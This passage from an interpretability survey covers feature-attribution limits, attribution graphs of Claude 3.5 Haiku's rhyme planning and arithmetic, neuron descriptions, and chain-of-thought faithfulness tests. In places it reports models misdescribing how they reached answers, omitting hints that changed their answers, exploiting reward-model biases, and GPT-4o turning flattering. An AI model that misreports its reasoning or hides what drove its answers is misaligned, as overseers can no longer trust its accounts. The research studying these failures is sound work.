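An auditor can conclude much less from a score of zero. The model |*t*| − 0.5 has an average output of 0 and returns 0 at *t* = 0.5, so its attribution there is zero, even though any small change in *t* changes the output. An auditor who takes zero to mean that a model doesn't depend on the feature will miss this model, while one who takes zero as a sign of dependence will raise a false alarm for every model that ignores the feature. Sensitivity and specificity again add up to at most 1.

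Even a nonzero score can't show that the dependence matters for this input. For example, a model that returns −0.5 for negative values of *t* and 0.5 for all others has an attribution of 0.5 at *t* = 0.5, although small changes in *t* don't affect its output there. If the method fills in only values that fit the known features, a feature the model ignores can also get a nonzero score because it is correlated with one the model uses.

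### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on tabular and image data, in which gradients and LIME did better than complete and linear methods such as SHAP. This is expected, since gradients and LIME describe how the output responds to changes in the input. Neither has to account for the difference between the output and an average that depends on faraway inputs.

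Their main advice is to state the question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In the example above, one query at *t* = 0.6 is enough, because *f* returns 0.6 and *g* returns 0.4. Computing Shapley values usually takes many queries anyway, so the auditor may already have obtained the answer and then lost it by averaging.

Real questions need more queries because the answer can vary. A standard bound on sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality, shows roughly how many. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of small, randomly chosen changes would raise the score, to within ε, with a probability of error of at most α. The number of changes to try is

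*n* = ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence, *n* is 18,445. For an error of five points, *n* is 738, which is enough for many audits. A small model can process either number of samples in seconds.

The number of features doesn't appear in this formula because a share can be estimated from a random sample. Ruling out every exception is much harder. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the number of checks needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. If a model has 30 yes-or-no features besides the postcode, and uses the postcode for only one combination of them, there are more than a billion combinations to check. But if the postcode affects one applicant in 1,000, changing it for 3,000 randomly chosen applicants gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

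Querying the model directly removes the assumption that the attribution reflects the behaviour in question, but other auxiliary assumptions remain. For example, raising an applicant's income in a file while leaving savings and taxes unchanged may produce a person who couldn't exist, and the model's output for that person may differ from the one the applicant would get after a real pay rise.

### Are real models too simple for the theorem to matter?

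Even if nobody would deploy a model like *g*, a deployed model's simplicity helps the auditor only if they know about it and use it.

In a linear model, the simplest case, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the score, the average income is €40,000 and the applicant earns €30,000. The SHAP value for income is then 0.02 × (−10) = −0.2. A higher income would raise the score, even though this value is negative. An auditor who knows the average and that the model is linear can divide −0.2 by −10 to recover the weight exactly.

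Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a general theory for tabular data. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on other inputs. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. This is because SHAP depends only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the one being explained. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other points in tiny regions that avoid those inputs.

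In Günther and colleagues' framework, no finite number of explanations for these rich classes lets the recipient exclude any behaviour on a finite sample of other inputs. This standard is demanding because it counts only what the recipient can exclude with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some behaviours improbable, and they accept that explanations can still be useful for debugging.

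The limit on depth may not help much in practice. A popular kind of model adds up the outputs of many trees, for example 100 trees of depth 6. Written as a single tree, it could need a depth of 600, and a limit that high excludes very little. Some evidence also suggests that models in use are less smooth than people imagine. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) compares one patient's SHAP value for age with those of the 50 most similar patients. Even among patients of nearly the same age, some values were positive and others negative.

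Nor does "informative" mean that the explanation answers the recipient's question. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) describes a simple regression model in which the feature that matters gets a SHAP score of 0 and the other gets 1/4. This table of outputs reproduces those scores for the input where both features are 1, if all four combinations are equally common:

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
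|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

From that input, changing feature 2 alone leaves the output at 1, while changing feature 1 alone raises it to 1.5. Adding feature 1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so feature 1 gets an attribution of zero. The model is a depth-2 tree, about as simple as a model with two features can be.

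Similar problems occur in models without the table's sudden jumps. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show them in regression models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, and in models that are as smooth as one likes. They call such scores misleading because they judge a score by whether the feature can change the current prediction. That is a reasonable test, but it isn't what a Shapley value measures.

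### Methods and hypotheses that the theorem doesn't cover

Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they correctly distinguish *f* from *g*. But they can be misleading about larger changes in the input. The function *t* + 0.001 sin(10,000*t*) stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. An auditor could find a slope of −9 at a point where raising *t* by 0.1 would raise the output by about 0.1.

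Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative when both the slope and its rate of change are limited. For example, if the slope at an input is 1 and changes by at most 4 per unit, increasing the input by less than 0.5 is certain to raise the output. Few auditors know such limits for their model, and finding them may be harder than querying the model.

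Another option is to change what the attribution measures. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output *v*(*S*) with a quantity that better fits the question. For example, *v*(*S*) could be 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees nearly the same output, and 0 otherwise. In the table above, fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, while fixing feature 2 doesn't, so feature 1 gets all the credit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also proposes attributions based on logic instead of averages.

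When two methods both meet the theorem's conditions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual requirements, which include completeness and linearity, tend to lead to similar attributions. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give income a high score, they may both be missing the same thing about the model's behaviour.

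Many hypotheses don't concern local changes. If an auditor asks how far a feature moves the output from its average, the correct answer for both *f* and *g* is 0.5, and SHAP gives that answer. An *ExSum* rule predicts attributions, so its validity isn't affected by the theorem. But the theorem does affect whether someone can conclude from the rule that replacing a word would make a review more positive.

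A hypothesis can also be about the data. For example, Haufe and colleagues ask whether a feature is associated with the correct answer. Popular methods fail that test because of suppressors, so even an attribution that this theorem doesn't cover may not suit the question.

### Same predictions, different attributions

So far, the auditor has been trying to learn about one fixed model, but many expectations are not about a particular model. For example, a criminologist may expect prior convictions to be the main reason for a high-risk score, whichever accurate model produced it. This expectation assumes that models which give the same answers do so for the same reasons.

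Suppose a loan dataset lists each applicant's annual and monthly salary. One model uses only the annual figure and another uses only the monthly one, but they give every real applicant the same score. SHAP faithfully attributes each model's score entirely to the column that model uses, so the two explanations differ.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often attributions differ in practice by training five kinds of model on each of 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and the fifth was logistic regression. Thackshanaramana then compared SHAP rankings for the test cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the total.

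The rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

The models made "the same predictions" only in the sense that they agreed on the class. One model could have given a defendant a 55% risk and another model 95%, and they often disagreed about other people. Logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate, at 79% compared with 82% to 83% for the others. Some of the differences in attribution must therefore reflect real differences between the models. Thackshanaramana also tried LIME on five of the datasets, and the gap between the two kinds of pairing shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, so part of the effect may be specific to SHAP.

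The study's central experiment is weaker than Thackshanaramana claims. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.37 for XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model accounts for the entire gap. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. Comparisons between different tree-based methods, which had average correlations of 0.59 to 0.73, are more useful.

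Neural networks with the same design can produce different attribution maps. *Signal or noise?* studied networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in their random seed. All performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of just 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task with few relevant segments.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated and several models are equally good, no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. In the salary example, a faithful ranking has to put the annual figure first for one model and the monthly figure first for the other. Combining the attributions of many models can give a more stable ranking, but that ranking no longer describes any single model.

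### What this does to an expected explanation

The choice of model can decide whether an expectation passes. Thackshanaramana included a public dataset of defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. For defendants that both XGBoost and logistic regression classed as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost, with 38% of the attribution, and age in logistic regression, with 42%. The XGBoost result would confirm the criminologist's expectation, and the logistic regression result would contradict it.

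On census data about income, XGBoost typically ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked years of education, sex and age highest. An auditor who expected sex to stay out of the top three would pass XGBoost and fail logistic regression. Passing XGBoost could be a mistake, though, because the "relationship" column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so the model may get information about sex from that column.

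An auditor should therefore decide in advance whether the hypothesis is about one model or about the task. If it is about the model that a court will use, the attributions of other models are irrelevant, and querying that model directly is the best test. If it comes from knowledge of the world, such as what drives reoffending, a mismatch in one model is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The auditor would need to train several kinds of accurate model and see whether the mismatch persists.

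Thackshanaramana proposes a score for this purpose, the average rank correlation between the attributions that different models give for the same case. When the score for four models was above 0.7, there was an 89% chance that a fifth model would agree with them, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets as the results, so they may work less well elsewhere. Models can also agree because they share a fault. For example, all ten kinds of COVID-19 classifier did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

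## A language model that plans its rhymes: an expectation refuted

Feature attributions relate a model's output to its inputs. Researchers can also test expectations about the steps in between by changing a model's internal activity and checking what happens to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Among other things, they studied how it completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

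A language model writes one token at a time, and its basic training consists of predicting the next one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers therefore guessed the model would write without much forethought until the end of the line and then pick a word that rhymed. They expected to see two parallel paths to the last word, one for sense and one for rhyme, and had even set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. Instead, they found "rabbit" and "habit" already active inside the model at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

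### How an attribution graph is built

The evidence came from an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and the model's output. Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. It has features in place of neurons, and only a small fraction of them are active at once. If *a*ₖ is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, the transcoder approximates the output of the MLP at layer *m* as

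*ŷ*ₘ = Σ *D*ₖₘ *a*ₖ,

where the sum runs over all layers *k* up to *m*, and the matrix *D*ₖₘ holds the learned effects of layer *k*'s features on layer *m*. Training reduces the error in *ŷ*ₘ and penalises active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.

Putting these features in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the test left out the easiest predictions. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the differences back as "error nodes" and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may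 compute that output through different steps.

An arrow in the graph shows one feature's contribution to another, which is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection. If a feature for the sound "it" has an activation of 2 and its connection to "rabbit" has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. Software then removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and researchers group similar features by hand.

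The graphs leave a lot unexplained. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so the explanation is incomplete wherever one of them matters. Because the attention patterns are copied from the original model, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they then test on the original model.

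### Changing the planned word

In the graph for the carrot couplet, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. If the model had chosen its rhyme by the line break, changing those word features should change the second line. The table lists what each hypothesis predicts.

| Intervention | If the model improvises | If the model plans | Result |
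|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | Little change, because the model has not chosen a word yet | A different ending | A line ending in "habit" |
| Inject "green", a feature from another poem, at the line break | Little change | A line ending in "green" | A sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and inject "green" at one token at a time | Most effect near the end of the line | Most effect at the line break | An effect only at the line break |

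A model could also store a rhyme at the line break but not use it until the last word. To test this, the researchers built a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to "like", by promoting features that come before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced wording that led up to "habit" instead.

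The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The paper doesn't report the rate without the injection, but it must be low, since a line ending in "light" would rarely be followed by one ending in "rabbit". With "rabbit" injected, one line ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as its sound.

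The 70% result shows that the model can write towards a word the researchers inserted. Suppression would test whether it was already writing towards a word of its own, but the paper reports no success rate for suppression across many poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other words, or the model doesn't always plan.

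### A wrong belief about a sound model

The researchers' expectation was a belief about how the model works, not a norm for how it should work, and they had to give it up. Nobody had argued that a model should avoid planning its rhymes, and the couplet both rhymed and made sense, so the model didn't need fixing. They were wrong to infer how a trained model works from the way it produces text. A model that predicts one token at a time can still plan, and planning may even help it predict, because the middle of a line of verse often depends on the rhyme to come.

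The interventions also tested some of the auxiliary assumptions behind the graph. The researchers made the changes in Claude itself, so a mechanism that existed only in the replacement model would probably have had no effect. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results, so they could not adjust the labels to fit. A crude disturbance of the model might have spoiled the rhyme, but it is unlikely to have produced the researchers' chosen word, "green".

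The experiments tested other assumptions less thoroughly. The method holds the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the words the model produces. Interventions also tend to push features well outside their usual range, where the model may behave differently than it does on ordinary text.

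### Adding 36 and 59

The same paper describes how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the answer as near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. One might have expected the model to have memorised the sum or to use the method taught in school.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They built a graph for the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. As far as the graph can show, the model's account of how it reached the correct answer was wrong. In the rhyme case, the researchers started with a wrong expectation, whereas here anyone who trusted the model's explanation would form one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating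 explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

The interventions on this circuit had mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both answers were in the nineties, which supports the idea of separate paths, but the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

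A better test came from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

A review of attribution-graph research by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of lookup tables. The review attributes this difference to transcoders, which can "shatter" geometric structures into separate features. It also notes that a graph traces a single calculation, so it can show how a model adds two particular numbers but does not directly show how it adds any two. Intervention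 tests can therefore support a graph that misses the general method.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Only Anthropic can look inside Claude, so nobody else can repeat the original experiment. Other researchers have tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, and their results differ.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a new rhyme, they averaged its internal activity over many lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. In nearly all the models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

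The researchers also tested whether the earlier words in a line lead up to the rhyme. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model fill the gap. If the earlier words led up to the rhyme, the model should choose a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Every model did. The researchers conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan.

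I think the evidence for the smallest models is weaker than that. For most models, altering the stored sound worked well only at the last word of the first line. A model that improvises would have to look back at that word when it needed a rhyme, so the alteration would change its rhyme too. Such a model could also do better than chance at filling the gap if it tended to end its lines where a rhyming word happened to fit.

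*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A model plans only if some internal representation causes it both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that lead to that word. The largest of the five Qwen3 models tested, with 14 billion parameters, met this standard on a simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it produces "accountant". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

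Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. When they swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The graphs suggested that these models start the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme from the first line as they near the end of the second. Anthropic's researchers had expected something similar of Claude.

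A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a simple classifier could often read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, especially in larger models. They then replaced the activity at one token with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the completion switched to the new rhyme, for four of their 14 models.

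| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Size alone can't explain this, because the Llama model is more than twice as large. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network, mostly through five attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Each percentage comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of prompts, and the test covered only the rhyme, not the words before it.

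Like the Claude study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used transcoder features. Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a poem missing only its last word and injected "around" at each of 31 tokens in turn. The word's probability stayed at about 5 in 100 million until the last token, where it jumped to 46%. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Claude's planning site, but corrected the claim in July 2026. The effective token comes directly before the missing word, and later experiments showed that the line break has no effect in the two small models studied. An injection that works only immediately before the rhyme is what one would expect if the model were improvising.

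The expectation that failed for Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be roughly right for many open models. The hypothesis that language models plan their rhymes is too broad to test unless researchers name the model and say what would count as planning.

### Can anyone refute a claim about a feature?

In their paper on rigorous interpretation, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should meet three standards before anyone uses it to evaluate the model. It should be falsifiable, because otherwise an engineer who edits a feature to fix a bug can't tell whether the diagnosis was right. It should be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and after small changes to the input. And it should be predictive, helping people anticipate failures they haven't yet seen.

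Because of these standards, they object to features that affect several behaviours, act inconsistently or compete with other features. When a feature affects several behaviours, a change in one of them doesn't reveal what the feature represents. When an intervention works only on some inputs, a defender can always call a failure an exception. And if switching off one competing feature has no effect, that refutes very little, because another may have taken over. In their view, a refutable claim needs a stable component, predictable effects and a criterion for failure.

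For example, the refusal feature that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder didn't carry over from chats to web text. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to the training data, since the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on the text it learned from. If an engineer edited the feature to change how a model refuses, the edit could do nothing in another setting.

The model itself may also work differently in chats. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. One feature for those biases was active in all 100 short messages when they were formatted as chats, but in only one without the formatting. So a claim about a model can be true in chats and false elsewhere. But researchers should state that limit before testing the claim, because otherwise they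 could excuse any failure by adding another limit.

By these standards, the rhyme study does fairly well on falsifiability. It named a word, a position and an expected output, and similar claims about other models have since failed. The injections into new poems tested predictions, and 30% of them failed for reasons nobody has explained. The study does worst on reproducibility, because outsiders can't rerun it. In half of the poems, no feature for a planned word turned up, but this can't count against planning as long as gaps in the transcoder could explain it. The gap-filling test by Maar and colleagues would help here because it doesn't use features.

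In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade such claims on six levels, from the presence of a feature to an explanation of the network's computation. A classifier that can detect the rhyme at the line break supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. To support a claim near the top, researchers must change the feature and measure what the model then does.

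Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against broader doubts, though not in direct reply to Lee and colleagues, whose paper came later. Potts points out that biologists aren't deterred from studying living organisms, and argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts also lists cases where analysis led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to improved designs for another kind of language model.

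This is a good answer to people who think the project is hopeless, but it doesn't address whether a particular claim about a feature can be refuted. The two sides have similar views on that point. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to become a form of evaluation, and Potts recommends judging the field claim by claim and strengthening its theory.

Potts concedes that the field has no success story in AI safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no one traced it to a circuit. To judge the risk of deploying a model in the near term, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests start to fail.

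## Explanations that language models write: testing them on changed inputs

Researchers had to look inside Claude to find out that its description of how it had added 36 and 59 was wrong. Many written explanations allow a simpler test, because a reason that applies to one question usually applies to others. If a model refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, raising the income on the form enough should change the answer. Anyone who can send the model a second question can run this test without a feature attribution.

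### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. They measure it in five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
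3. A reader who has seen the original question, answer and explanation predicts the model's answer to each new question. If the explanation doesn't settle the answer, the reader makes no prediction and the question doesn't count.
4. The model answers the new questions.
5. Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers.

In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The table extends this example with invented answers.

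| New question | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No |
| Can bats fly? | None, because bats aren't birds | Not counted |

The precision is 1/3 because the explanation is faulty, although the model is right about every bird. A reader who ignored the explanation and relied on ordinary knowledge would have predicted all three answers.

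The explanation "eagles can fly" would be more precise but would cover only questions about eagles. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions for which an explanation allows a prediction. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated.

On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

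The test can detect bad explanations. When the researchers made models justify an answer the models had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. By contrast, how plausible people found an explanation barely predicted its precision (the correlation was about 0.02), so choosing the explanations that people like best would not make them more accurate.

### Sentences that describe a neuron

A description of a neuron also predicts how the neuron will respond to new inputs. If a neuron responds to "days of the week", it should be active for "Thursday" and inactive for "Philadelphia".

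In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on ten passages, five that had produced its strongest activity and five chosen at random. A description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and only about 1,700 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions. They treated each as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description covers and nothing else. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. To find false negatives, they searched a large collection of texts for words that activated the neuron and checked whether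 the description covered them.

The neurons were active for only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of what activated the neurons. For example, the "days of the week" neuron was inactive for "Thursday" in one sentence but active in another about the Declaration of Independence.

OpenAI's score could easily miss such errors. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

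Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons to represent the concept. If a neuron stores the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activity with its activity from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran this kind of test on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, while neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept had far more.

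This second result refutes the claim that the neuron affects the answer, which is stronger than the claim that it responds to years. A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting the answer, as the sentiment neuron did. An engineer who wants to edit a model needs the stronger claim to be true.

Some descriptions are also too vague to refute. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

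#### How newer descriptions score

Researchers now mostly describe the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system called Delphi cut the cost of scoring explanations by a factor of about 150, partly by asking a judge model only whether a passage activates the feature.

High scores still have to be compared with a baseline. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, scores descriptions of features. A language model writes a description of a feature from 15 passages, which is then scored on 14 others, four chosen because the feature is active in them and ten chosen at random. If the feature is inactive in the random passages, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. Korznikov and colleagues tested a more demanding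 baseline, partly random autoencoders, whose features scored almost as well as those of fully trained ones.

Some scores can be obtained without a description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) rebuilt Delphi's test items and looked for patterns in their layout. With one setting, the feature's peak activity is always at the same position in the passage, so a simulation that always predicted a peak there scored 0.466. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in scores, so comparing scores from different papers is risky.

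*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a test closer to Huang and colleagues' approach. A language model reads the description and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the researchers run these texts through the model being explained. They also amplify the feature and check whether a judge can recognise its effect on that model's writing from the description. A description can pass one test and fail the other.

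### Hints that change an answer

Another model writes a neuron's description, but a language model can also explain its own answers. Reasoning models do this before they answer, in a step-by-step text called a chain of thought.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions something that changed its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted option. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

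Young extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 questions. Each model answered each question without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the answer to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

| Hint | Cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged it |
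|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, was excluded because it changed too few answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not do consistently better.

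These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judge applied a broader criterion. A second classifier, which first searched for keywords, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's hint. Models may often mention the professor but then present the answer as the result of their own reasoning.

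Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. The gap matters mainly for users who see only the final answer.

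Some of the answers may also have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, which many tests of faithfulness ignore. Young used settings meant to prevent this but ran each question only once without a hint. If a second run would have changed 6% of the answers, spread evenly over the three other options, about 2% would match the hinted option by chance. For a model that seemed to follow 20% of the hints, this means that the hint would not have caused the change in one of every ten such cases, and a chain of thought that left it out would be correct.

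### False accounts and incomplete ones

Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. A chain of thought that gives real reasons for an option but doesn't mention the professor's hint is incomplete, whereas "All birds can fly" is false as a description of how the model in the table answers.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments confuse these two failures. With three small models, the usual test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. When the researchers replaced those chains with three dots, in many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the model had been using the text even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint can still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer.

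They then generated 128 responses to each question and calculated how often at least one in a group of *k* would mention the hint, among responses that followed it. With *n* such responses, *c* of which mention the hint, the chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For one model and the professor's hint, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra responses made little difference for hints in metadata or in marks beside the options.

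Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. However, if each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user normally reads only one response, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Whether an explanation is false or incomplete matters to someone trying to repair the model, but an explanation that omits the deciding factor can mislead a user as badly as a false one.

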